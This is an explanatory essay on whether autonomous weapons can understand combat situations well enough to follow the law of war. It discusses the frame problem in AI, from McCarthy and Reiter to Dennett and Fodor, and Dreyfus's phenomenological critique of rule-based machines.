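# Situational understanding, common sense and the frame problem in combat decisions

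## What must someone understand before deciding to attack?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some critics object that machines lack the open-ended grasp of a situation needed to tell a lawful and justified target from someone the attacker must spare. This argument, called the understanding objection, draws on two older bodies of thought. The first is work on the frame problem, a puzzle from AI research about how a reasoner can find what is relevant without examining everything. The second is the phenomenological critique of AI, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and others held that people grasp situations through bodily skill and a shared way of life rather than by applying rules to facts.

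JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. They gave an expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, but most participating governments thought that law was not designed with automated targeting in mind.

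### A mother, two children and a soldier

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a fully autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

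To read the scene as harmless, an observer has to know a good deal that no single image contains:

- Some things shaped like guns are toys, and children point them at people without meaning any harm.
- Children go on playing in places where there is a war.
- The woman is running to the children, though from where the soldier stands she may seem to be running at the soldier.
- Parents run towards children in danger, and the danger she has in mind is probably the soldier.
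- Her shouting is a scolding or a warning, not a signal to someone out of sight.
- If nobody fires, the likeliest next event is that she takes the children away.

Much of this is common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and customs that people use without stating it. Combining this knowledge gives situational understanding, which means knowing what is happening in a scene, what matters and what is likely to follow.

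The list is incomplete, and it is hard to see how anyone could complete it. Suppose that one of the guns is real, or that attackers in the same district have twice that month run at patrols with explosives under their clothes. The woman's movements are the same as before, but the soldier now has a reason to interpret them differently. Another fact could restore the first interpretation, for example that she lives in the house behind the soldier and the patrol passes her every morning. This is what critics mean when they call the required understanding open-ended.

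### The legal minimum

The law of war requires attackers to interpret such scenes. The main text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of a 2026 missile strike, notes that lawyers widely treat the protocol's rules on military objectives and precautions as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined it.

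Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The mother and her children are therefore protected from the start, and the soldier does not need proof of their innocence before holding fire.

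That protection can lapse. Under Article 51 civilians keep it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so what counts is what a person is doing and when. Combatants can gain protection, too. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat, or out of the fight: a person in the enemy's power, one who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or one whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself. In each case the person must also abstain from hostile acts and not try to escape. The article covers those whom an attacker should recognise as out of the fight in the circumstances, as well as those whom he does recognise, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse. (Feigning surrender to exploit an enemy's trust is perfidy, which Article 37 prohibits.)

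Under Article 57, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to verify that the target is lawful. If it turns out not to be, the attack must be called off or suspended. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari for the Lieber Institute, divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, classifies the target under the law, and confirms that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. The last task is easy to overlook. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, Sari remarks, and still not know whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

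None of this requires certainty. The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, a standard called the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* that defends some uses of autonomous weapons, argues that the same wounded man can therefore be off limits to one attacker and not to another. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear that he is helpless, but a pilot strafing it usually cannot, and the law does not expect the pilot to know what only the infantry could.

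The belief that a target is military has to be reasonable as well as honest. In February 2026, a missile strike killed at least 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible and traced the error to a database that still listed the building as part of a naval base, years after it had become a school, although satellite images showed its playgrounds. Just Security argues that relying on such old data about a fixed site is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify the target, even if the planners sincerely believed it was military.

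### What makes a weapon autonomous

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ in detail but agree that the weapon itself selects the target. The Pentagon defines one as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same wording. The UN expert group, in its draft *Rolling Text* (2025), added "identify" before "select" and made clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set the parameters of its targets in advance.

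These definitions cover much more than humanoid robots. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) and the close-in guns that ships use to shoot down missiles. Each applies force when a sensor reading matches a "target profile", a general description such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed. A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones whose crews pick each target, and software that only advises a human.

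The Israeli Harpy shows how little understanding some of these weapons need. Its operators launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at the source if they match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. Comparing a signal with a library requires almost none of the knowledge on the list above, so the objection is weak for a Harpy over open desert. It is much stronger when the target is a person, or an object whose status depends on how people are using it. The ICRC makes a similar distinction when it calls on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants them to prohibit any whose workings and effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and to restrict all others.

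A human who chooses the particular target can finish all four of Sari's tasks before launch, but if the weapon chooses, the target has to be confirmed after activation, when no human is there to do it. The ICRC holds that the commander must judge beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet selected, and concludes that the law must allow the machine to do part of the verifying. The toy gun example is a problem for both positions. A commander who activates a weapon at dawn cannot know which children will be playing in the street at noon, so either the commander has to keep the weapon out of streets where children might play or the weapon has to be able to handle their presence.

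### The objection, step by step

With these pieces in place, the understanding objection runs as follows.

1. Whoever or whatever selects a person for attack must be able to tell lawful and justified targets from people whom the attacker must spare.
2. In many combat situations, only an open-ended grasp of the context can do this reliably.
3. An autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, when no human is there to supply that grasp.
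4. Machines lack it.
5. So in those situations machines should not make the decision to attack.

The most direct legal reply to the step about context comes from *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which argues that critics wrongly assume the law requires attackers to read minds. A soldier who wants to surrender has to show it, for instance by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, and machines can recognise those patterns. Where fighters wear no uniform, the law requires everyone, human or machine, to hold fire until a person does something hostile. The main questions are then whether the person has a weapon and is directing it at someone, which the article considers suitable for object recognition. It concedes that some participation, such as acting as a lookout or phoning in mortar fire, is hard to see. A cautious system would treat those people as civilians and let some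 fighters go.

This reply shrinks the problem, since a weapon that holds fire when in doubt needs less understanding than one that must classify everybody, but it doesn't solve the case of the toy guns. If a child aims a plastic rifle at a soldier, the answer to both questions is yes unless the recogniser can tell plastic from steel. Holding fire when in doubt won't stop a system that confidently mistakes the toy for a real rifle. A better camera might fix that case, but the critic argues that there will be others in which the visible act itself needs interpreting.

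Maya Brehm makes the opposing case in a 2019 policy note for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons. Brehm argues that legal categories such as direct participation do not correspond to sensor data, because applying them takes a value judgement about concrete circumstances. In Brehm's view, detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures and location. This seems too strong as a general claim. In a battle between uniformed armies, a uniform and a rifle are usually enough to establish a person's status, except for medics, the wounded and those surrendering. Brehm's description is much more accurate for a town where civilians also carry guns.

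### Three versions of the claim about machines

The claim that machines lack this understanding can mean that they could never have it, that they do not have it now, or that they have less of it than soldiers do. People who agree on the conclusion often hold different versions of the claim, and each version needs a different kind of evidence.

Only the in-principle version would support a ban that holds however much the technology improves. The case for it has to rest mostly on a philosophical account of what understanding is and why no machine could have it. Performance is still relevant, because the claim would be hard to defend if machines came to handle unfamiliar scenes as well as people do. Its defender might answer that competent behaviour is not understanding, but the question would then be what killing means, rather than whether machines can tell people apart. Brehm's note includes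 an argument of this sort, that killing must be intentional to be meaningful and that intention requires understanding the significance of the act. On that view, a machine would do wrong in killing a fighter even if it never mistook a child for one. No accuracy test could confirm or refute this view, so it is better treated as a separate moral objection.

The present-day version is an empirical claim about current systems, so it may become outdated. Testing it requires trials in realistic, changing surroundings, with scenes the designers did not foresee and opponents who try to deceive the system. A high score on ordinary images is weak evidence, because the cases that matter are uncommon and look like the easy ones. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC found it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against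 humans would not pose a significant risk of violations, towards wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. This is an expert judgement, not a measured error rate. Sari, who is far more favourable to delegation, acknowledges wide agreement that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is beyond current systems. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that machines can already match uniforms and recognise the gestures of surrender. Those abilities are compatible with the doubts above, because matching a uniform is a far narrower task than interpreting behaviour, such as working out why a woman is running.

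The comparative version requires error rates for both machines and people, measured under the same conditions and with the same information. It also matters which errors each makes. Minab shows that the human rate is not zero. A machine with no understanding could still kill fewer people by mistake than a human would, if it waited longer or had less reason to fire first.

The comparison also depends on what the attacker would otherwise use, which may not be a soldier with a clear view. The *Bombs, Bots* article describes a hypothetical enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well would kill the soldiers, along with three to five civilians whose mops and telephone receivers it mistook for rifles and pistols. The article argues that if the bomb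 is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the law would require the attacker to prefer the drone. An obvious objection is that the drone singles out cleaners and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. The article replies that the human's target is the headquarters in both cases, and that the drone merely executes a process directed at it. That reply depends on a human having already chosen a lawful target. No human has done so for a drone patrolling the street where the children play, so the fair comparison there is with the soldier.

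## What is the frame problem, and why would it matter in combat?

A drone patrolling a street where children play has to keep its record of the scene up to date. Each time something happens there, a few of the stored facts become false and most stay true. The seemingly trivial task of telling which facts have changed occupied AI researchers for some twenty years, and philosophers who studied their difficulties thought they saw a deeper problem behind them. Both problems are called the "frame problem", so it is easy to cite a solution to the technical one as though it also settled the philosophical one.

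### What an action leaves alone

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could prove that a plan would work. One of their plans was to look up someone's number in the phone book and dial it. They could not prove that this would work until they added a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book, because nothing in their formulas implied it.

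The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Someone in a house paints a red object blue, then carries it into the garden. One formula states that painting an object changes its colour, and another that moving an object changes its position. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the two formulas prove only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that carrying it changed its colour again.

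The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which state that a given kind of action does not affect a given property. For example, moving a thing does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, the number of frame axioms is close to the number of actions times the number of properties. A battlefield model with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties would need up to about 100,000 of them, nearly all as trivial as "starting a truck does not change who is wounded". In *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, a university tutorial, Mikhail Soutchanski (2025) puts the worst case at twice that number, because a fact that stays true and a fact that stays false each need an axiom. Somebody has to think of all these axioms, and the program has to reason with them quickly enough to be useful.

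The narrow frame problem, then, is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

### Assuming that facts persist

People seem to manage by assuming that a fact stays true until they learn that something has changed it. This persistence assumption is hard to write in classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A conclusion reached by default must be withdrawn if new information contradicts it. For example, if the person carrying the red object drops it into a pot of paint, we can no longer conclude that it is still red.

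In the 1980s researchers therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. In McCarthy's version, any change to a fact counts as an abnormality, and the logic keeps only histories with no more abnormality than the known events require. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), a note on a paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy judged that this kind of reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem.

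That was premature. A year later Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, published a counterexample that became famous as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Every reader concludes that the victim dies. The logic could not reach that conclusion, because two histories passed its test:

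- The gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the victim. The one abnormality is that the victim stops being alive.
- The gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the shot does nothing. The one abnormality is that the gun stops being loaded.

Only what is true in both histories can be proved, so the only conclusion about the victim is that he ends up dead or alive. The sensible history is the one in which changes happen as late as possible, but the logics of the time could not express a preference for it. Other researchers soon proposed logics that could. Hanks and McDermott were not much reassured, because the right answer now depended entirely on that preference, which someone had to supply from outside the logic.

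They added in an aside that if several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. This point matters more for weapons than the puzzle does. How long a fact can be trusted depends on the fact. A runway will probably be in the same place next year, but a man holding a rifle may no longer be holding it a second later. The bare persistence assumption sets no limit on how long a fact can be trusted, and the database behind the Minab strike went wrong in this way.

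### Reiter's solution and its conditions

Raymond Reiter of the University of Toronto found a way to keep the persistence assumption and stay within ordinary logic. As Soutchanski explains it, the method starts by listing, for each property, every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false. It then assumes that both lists are complete. Each property now needs only one formula, called a successor-state axiom:

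$F(x, do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma^+_F(x,a,s) \lor (F(x,s) \land \lnot \gamma^-_F(x,a,s))$

Here *s* is the situation before the action *a*, and *do(a,s)* is the situation after it. The two gammas stand for the two lists. In words, *x* has property *F* after an action if and only if the action gave *x* that property, or *x* already had it and the action did not remove it.

Suppose a man can come to hold a rifle only by picking it up or accepting it from someone, and can stop holding it only by putting it down or having someone take it. Then after any event, he is holding a rifle if he has just picked one up or accepted one, or if he already had one and has neither put it down nor had it taken. A truck driving past is none of these events, so he still has the rifle, and no separate rule about trucks and rifles is needed.

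Reiter's method needs only one formula per property, plus one per action to state when that action is possible. For the battlefield above, that makes 1,100 formulas, compared with 100,000 or 200,000 under the old method. The 1,100 doesn't include some routine formulas stating that actions with different names are different actions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved", and the history since then supports that. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Vladimir Lifschitz recounts that even an earlier proposal of Reiter's turned out to work. Many had given up on this default rule from 1980 after the Yale shooting problem, but the Yale researchers had tested only a closely related rule. Reiter's rule later became the basis of important applications. A critic who says that machines cannot fight lawfully because they cannot represent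 what stays the same therefore relies on a difficulty that AI has largely dealt with.

Soutchanski describes the solution as working "sometimes", when actions happen one at a time, take no time and have outcomes that are certain, and when somebody has already spelled out their indirect effects. Researchers have extended the approach to cover time and continuous change, among other things. Two difficulties remain, and combat makes both worse.

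One limit is that the formula works only from actions the system knows about. If the man walks behind a wall and hands his rifle to a friend, that action is on the list, but no sensor has detected it, so the system still records him as having the rifle. The other limit is that the method stays compact only because few actions affect any given property. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, gave detonating a bomb as an exception, because it changes most of the properties of most of the things in a room. After an air strike, the stored facts about who is alive, who is armed and who can still fight all become doubtful at once. Some people who were lawful targets a second earlier may now be wounded, and therefore protected.

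Fodor also defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe while his refrigerator is switched on. Flipping one switch then changes an astronomical number of facts, so whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one tracks. Fridgeons are easy to describe in logic, but it is unclear what justifies leaving them out. Some properties that matter in war behave similarly. When a commander surrenders a garrison, the status of every soldier in it changes at once, although none of them has moved.

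Choosing the lists is also difficult. Someone can write down, more or less completely, how a man comes to hold a rifle, but nobody can do that for how a person comes to be a threat. Whether the mother running after her children looked like a threat depended on where she lived and what had recently happened in the district. The broader frame problem begins here, because facts like these can come from anywhere.

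### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), introduced the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1's memory contains that fact, but its program never infers that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb. In effect, it applies the persistence assumption to the bomb's location, because nothing in the plan mentions moving a bomb.

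The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of those to ignore, when its bomb goes off too.

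R2D1 fails because it has to examine each implication in order to dismiss it. Dennett concluded that the designers need a system that actually ignores most of what it knows and works with a well-chosen part, without first examining the rest. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem as explaining how systems that work without magic can be "adaptively sensitive to context-dependent relevance".

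More accurate knowledge would not solve the problem. Dennett imagined R1D1 with perfect probabilities for everything. It would assign a probability of 0.5 to the door opening inwards, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. Only the last of these matters, and R1D1 would still have to find it among all the others.

McCarthy wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow puzzle and thought "prediction problem" would suit the wider one, which he did not think was solved. His *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* also describes a weakness of the programs of the day that researchers called brittleness. These programs worked in a limited domain because their builders had debugged the particular collection of facts inside them. Adding more true facts could make a program that had drawn only true conclusions start drawing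 false ones. If a targeting program were built that way, new, correct intelligence could make its results worse.

One proposal from that period was to store stereotypes of typical scenes, each with its usual contents and the usual next event. A program with a good stock of them can pick out the relevant features without searching for them. Dennett granted that such programs did well while the world matched their stereotypes or varied from them in ways the designers had expected. When it varied in unexpected ways, the programs could not recover, and he compared their behaviour to that of insects trapped in a fixed routine. This matters in combat because an enemy has every reason to create situations the designers did not expect.

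### Anything may matter

Fodor gave the problem its broadest form, calling it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument rests on a comparison with science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. He held that everyday belief works the same way, so the facts that could bear on a question can't be marked off in advance. For example, men firing rifles from a rooftop may be celebrating the national football team's win rather than attacking, but few designers would think to include football results in a targeting file.

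Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining in computational terms how minds form beliefs. He was asking how it occurs to someone that football might be relevant. Once it has, looking up the result is easy. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, out of billions, in a fraction of a second, but as the encyclopedia points out, somebody had to type in those two words.

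Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" reinterpretation of the original puzzle. They thought it was a mistake to take his version too seriously, though the worries behind it deserved an answer. Their view seems about right for weapons. Anything may turn out to matter, but Fodor's argument doesn't show how often remote facts do. If football decided one rooftop decision in a million, a weapon could ignore it and still do better than most soldiers. The understanding objection depends on such facts often deciding who is a target in towns at war, and if they do, the problem is serious.

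### Paralysis or rashness

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, applied Dennett's story to the ethical governor, a software component proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that blocks a robot's lethal action unless coded legal and mission constraints are met. To apply the constraints, the software has to work out which possible lethal consequences matter in the situation at hand, and Klincewicz argued that it can fail at this in two ways. A weapon that examines every consequence will sit idle like R1D1 and R2D1, whereas human soldiers, he wrote, "at least know when to stop thinking". A weapon that acts without examining every consequence will be rash like R1 and will kill people it should have spared.

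Klincewicz found the frame problem hidden in one of Arkin's own simulations. A drone has found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south, and the software assesses whether it may fire. The description already identifies the hospital, the building and the taxi as the relevant things. Klincewicz also raised the separate problem of how the program's symbols come to stand for such things. He went on to argue that any software able to overcome the frame problem would be so complex and full of bugs that enemies could hijack the weapon.

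As it stands, the dilemma leaves out a middle option, since a program can search some consequences without searching them all. Chess programs follow the more promising lines until their time runs out. A weapon could likewise check the likeliest and the worst consequences first, stop at a deadline, and hold fire if the matter was still unsettled. R1D1's endless deductions are fatal because Dennett's bomb goes off while it deliberates. Delay is also dangerous for some weapons, such as a ship's gun facing an incoming missile. But a weapon sent out to attack can usually let a target go, and the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian also supports holding fire. For these weapons, paralysis is mostly a military failure, which gives commanders a reason not to buy them but is not a moral objection to their use.

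Rashness is harder to prevent. A deadline ends the search but does not ensure that it covered the relevant facts. In the rooftop case, the software might reach a confident answer in milliseconds without ever considering football. The rule to hold fire when in doubt would not apply, because the software would not have registered any uncertainty.

Rules of thumb about what to check face a similar objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Fodor. Any real reasoner has to stop searching somewhere, but that does not explain how to find the right place to stop. This is a good philosophical objection, but it is less damaging for an engineer, because a designer can fix the stopping point in advance when the mission involves few relevant facts. A Harpy searching for radar signals over empty desert needs only a handful, whereas nobody could list all the relevant facts for a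 street with children, toy guns and a frightened mother. The dilemma therefore weakens as the surroundings become simpler and less open-ended.

Klincewicz concedes that an approximate solution might be enough, that people dispute whether the frame problem exists at all, and that it may arise only for programs that reason with symbols and rules, which would leave out many learned systems. To anyone who doubts the problem, he argues more simply that there is a vast gap between software like the ethical governor and the common sense that people and animals have. This claim is easier to defend than the dilemma, but it describes one kind of software and doesn't establish a limit on machines in general.

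His contrast with soldiers is the weakest part of the argument. Soldiers do stop thinking, but R1 did too. The contrast holds only if soldiers stop at the right point, and people often do not. Dennett stressed that very intelligent people overlook large flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards, like the obstacle on the stairs that nobody considered before moving the piano. He suggested that if people seldom paint themselves into corners, it may be less because they plan well than because they remember stories about fools who did, and keep checking as they go.

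On that account, people cope with the frame problem rather than solve it, and a machine might be able to cope too. A weapon can check again just before impact, and designers can store lessons from past mistakes. But Dennett added that coping this way requires recalling the right lesson at the right moment and recognising trouble as it approaches. He took surprise as a sign of this ability. Someone fetching a beer glass is startled to find it glued to the shelf, because they expected it to lift. A soldier surprised to hear a gunman giggle likewise has a reason to look again before firing. Software with no expectation about how gunmen sound would lack that reason, however many consequences it had checked.

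## Why did Dreyfus and other phenomenologists think machines cannot grasp situations?

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes how people experience things, before any theory of what causes the experience. Phenomenologists would say that the soldier is surprised to hear a gunman giggle because he is already involved in a situation where some things matter to him, and the giggle doesn't belong there, not because he carries a list of the sounds gunmen make. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, used descriptions like this to argue that programs made of facts and rules would never cope with everyday situations.

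### The regress

The argument starts from the point that someone has to recognise when a rule applies. One of Dreyfus's examples is a knife, whose meaning depends on whether the setting is domestic, medical or violent. A program must therefore identify the setting before it can make sensible use of the fact that a knife is present.

Each rule for recognising a context depends on a wider context to determine when it applies. Suppose an engineer gives a weapon the rule that a man advancing with a long blade is a threat. The rule fails in a market, where butchers carry knives between stalls, so the engineer adds an exception for markets, which the weapon must then be able to recognise. The engineer programs it to look for stalls and a crowd, but stalls also make good cover for an ambush, and the crowd may be rioting. To tell these situations apart, the weapon needs more facts, such as the hour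 and whether anyone is buying anything, and rules based on those facts have exceptions too.

Dreyfus took the core of this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked which rules people use to apply a rule. If each rule needs another rule to apply it, the regress never ends. People do apply rules, so for them it must stop somewhere. Dreyfus considered three ways a program might stop it.

- Some features might mean the same thing everywhere. A red spot sets off feeding in a baby herring gull, for example. Dreyfus thought that nothing has this fixed effect on adult humans.
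- The program might start from the widest context of all, human life in general, and work down. The programmer would then have to write out everything that people take for granted in being human.
- The program might carry over its reading of the previous moment and update it, as people seem to do. Dreyfus answered that this moves the regress back in time, because the program still needs a first context to update.

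He dismissed fixed features too quickly for some military purposes. For a Harpy, a hostile radar signal works much like the gull's red spot. The law of war has also created signs of this kind for people, such as uniforms, the red cross and the white flag. These are meant to have the same meaning in every situation, so soldiers often don't have to interpret the scene. But a white sheet on a balcony may be laundry, and the mother running after her children shows no agreed sign.

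### What people have instead of rules

Dreyfus drew his alternative from two earlier philosophers, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He took from Heidegger the claim that people encounter things as already having a place in their activities, rather than perceiving neutral objects first and attaching meanings to them afterwards. Heidegger's example is a car's indicator, which makes sense only within the whole practice of driving, including vehicles, regulations and people giving way to each other.

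Dreyfus borrowed an example closer to combat from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A man who has fallen among thugs senses "the menace in that bulge in his pocket". Fear for his life has already organised the scene around what could hurt him, so he doesn't list the bulge's possible causes and work out their probabilities. Dreyfus would likewise answer Fodor's question of how a remote fact ever comes to mind by saying that a person's concerns make it stand out, so no search is needed.

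The argument about the body came from Merleau-Ponty. A blind man who has learned to use a stick feels the objects at its tip and no longer notices the pressure in his palm. Ordinary seeing is also a skill, in which people move and refocus until they can see what is in front of them well enough for what they are trying to do. A soldier who cannot make out what a figure is carrying might shift sideways or wait for the figure to turn.

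This is a persuasive description of experience, but it explains less than Dreyfus needed. It does not explain how a nervous system makes the bulge stand out, and Dreyfus reports that Merleau-Ponty himself admitted bodily skill seems "magical" from the point of view of science. Taylor's example also shows that involvement in a situation can make the wrong things salient, since the frightened man would sense the same menace if the bulge were something harmless.

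### Five stages of skill

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, later studied how people acquire skills, with funding from the US Air Force. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) drew on pilot interviews, flight manuals, and accounts of learning chess and jazz. They argued that learners start with abstract rules and come to depend on experience of concrete cases as they become experts, which reverses the usual view of learning.

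| Stage | What the performer goes by | Example from flying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience | Reads the instruments and moves the controls as the rules prescribe |
| Competence | Guidelines about patterns that only experience teaches | Recognises that the aircraft is close to stalling and knows how to correct it |
| Proficiency | A view of the whole situation, in which the current goal makes some patterns important | While landing, watches the approach and ignores the terrain beyond the runway, until a second attempt looks likely and that terrain starts to matter |
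| Expertise | An immediate response to a familiar type of situation | Has the experience of flying, rather than of operating an aircraft, and performs worse on stopping to reflect |
| Mastery | The expert's response, with no attention left over for monitoring it | Becomes wholly absorbed in a dogfight |

(The brothers' own flying examples stop at expertise, so the dogfight is an added illustration.) On this model, a weapon that applies written rules to sensor readings remains a novice, however many rules it has.

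The brothers cited an experiment on logical reasoning as support. Twenty-four people had to decide which of four envelopes to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter has a five-penny stamp. Twenty-two got it right, but only seven of the same people did when the problem used arbitrary symbols. The brothers concluded that familiarity with concrete situations is essential to human intelligence.

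The experiment suggests that people reason better about familiar things, but it doesn't show how the brain stores that familiarity. The paper concedes that it has no argument in principle against the brain storing experience as abstract rules over context-free features, though it finds "not a shred of experimental evidence" that the brain does so. The model therefore describes how skill feels and develops, and whether experienced soldiers decide this way is a separate empirical question. Even if they do, it wouldn't follow that a machine has to decide the same way.

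### When nobody can state the rule

Alan Turing had anticipated part of the argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing thought it might be impossible to write rules of conduct for every circumstance, but that human behaviour could still follow laws. By the same reasoning, a soldier may be unable to explain how he knew the woman was harmless, even though some mechanism in his brain worked it out.

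Dreyfus accepted that the nervous system obeys physics, and even that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. He denied that this helped AI researchers, who wanted to write rules about things like guns and mothers rather than equations about neurons. He also doubted that a physical simulation was feasible, citing a calculation by the physicist Hans Bremermann that no system can process more than about $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits per second per gram of its mass. That is a poor argument, because the brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, is subject to the same limit and operates well within it.

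The AI researcher Seymour Papert was much ruder. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a 1968 reply to an earlier version of the critique, he accused Dreyfus of treating "his inability to imagine how a particular algorithm can be carried out" as evidence that no algorithm could do the job.

Papert has turned out to be partly right. A table in Dreyfus's book lists intelligent activities and the kinds of program suited to each, and it gives "None" for translating natural language in context and for recognising varied and distorted patterns. Schuering and Schmid revisit the book in *What Can Computers Do Now?* and report that computers now handle image and text tasks at a human level. These computers learn from data instead of following the hand-written rules that Dreyfus attacked, so his defenders can argue that this success partly supports his critique.

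Chess is a more awkward case for the phenomenologists. Dreyfus thought that masters see at a glance which areas of the board are promising, and that programs without this ability would eventually run into trouble. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without this ability, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Chess has a fixed board and complete information, which a street does not, so Deep Blue's win is little evidence about whether machines can tell civilians from fighters. But it does show that describing how people do something doesn't prove that it is the only way to do it.

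The regress argument therefore applies to fewer machines than its reputation suggests, though it is strong against programs that must recognise every context by explicit rules. Dreyfus said he knew of no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, from components sufficiently like a human's. He also left open whether a computer might start with a few fixed responses, as a baby does, and learn the rest.

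### Would a robot body help?

Dreyfus noticed one promising development at the Stanford Research Institute, where a team simulating a mobile robot spent 90 per cent of the simulation effort on the robot's surroundings. The team concluded that it would be cheaper to build a real robot and let it get information from the world as needed. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned this idea into a research programme, with robots that reacted directly to their surroundings and kept little or no internal model of them.

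Michael Wheeler used such robots to answer Dreyfus. He agreed with the Heideggerian description of people as always already in a context, but wanted to know how a physical mechanism could be like that. He divided the frame problem into how a system acts flexibly within a given context and how it adapts to new contexts when their number has no limit.

For the first half, Wheeler proposed mechanisms that respond to only one kind of thing. A female cricket finds a mate with ears and nerves tuned to the male's song, so she never has to judge whether other noises are relevant. The Harpy works on much the same principle. A targeting system for a town would also need a solution to the second half. For that, Wheeler looked to systems in which many parts continually change one another's behaviour, so that the whole can reorganise itself as circumstances change. His evidence for this was much weaker,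 because it came from simple robots in laboratories, which are very different from a market or a checkpoint.

In a 2007 paper on the failures of "Heideggerian AI", Dreyfus argued that things would matter to a machine as they matter to people only if it had something like our body, needs and culture. A drone can move and sense, for example, but it doesn't get tired or fear for a child. This argument goes much further than the regress argument, because it would count against learned systems and robots as much as rule-based ones.

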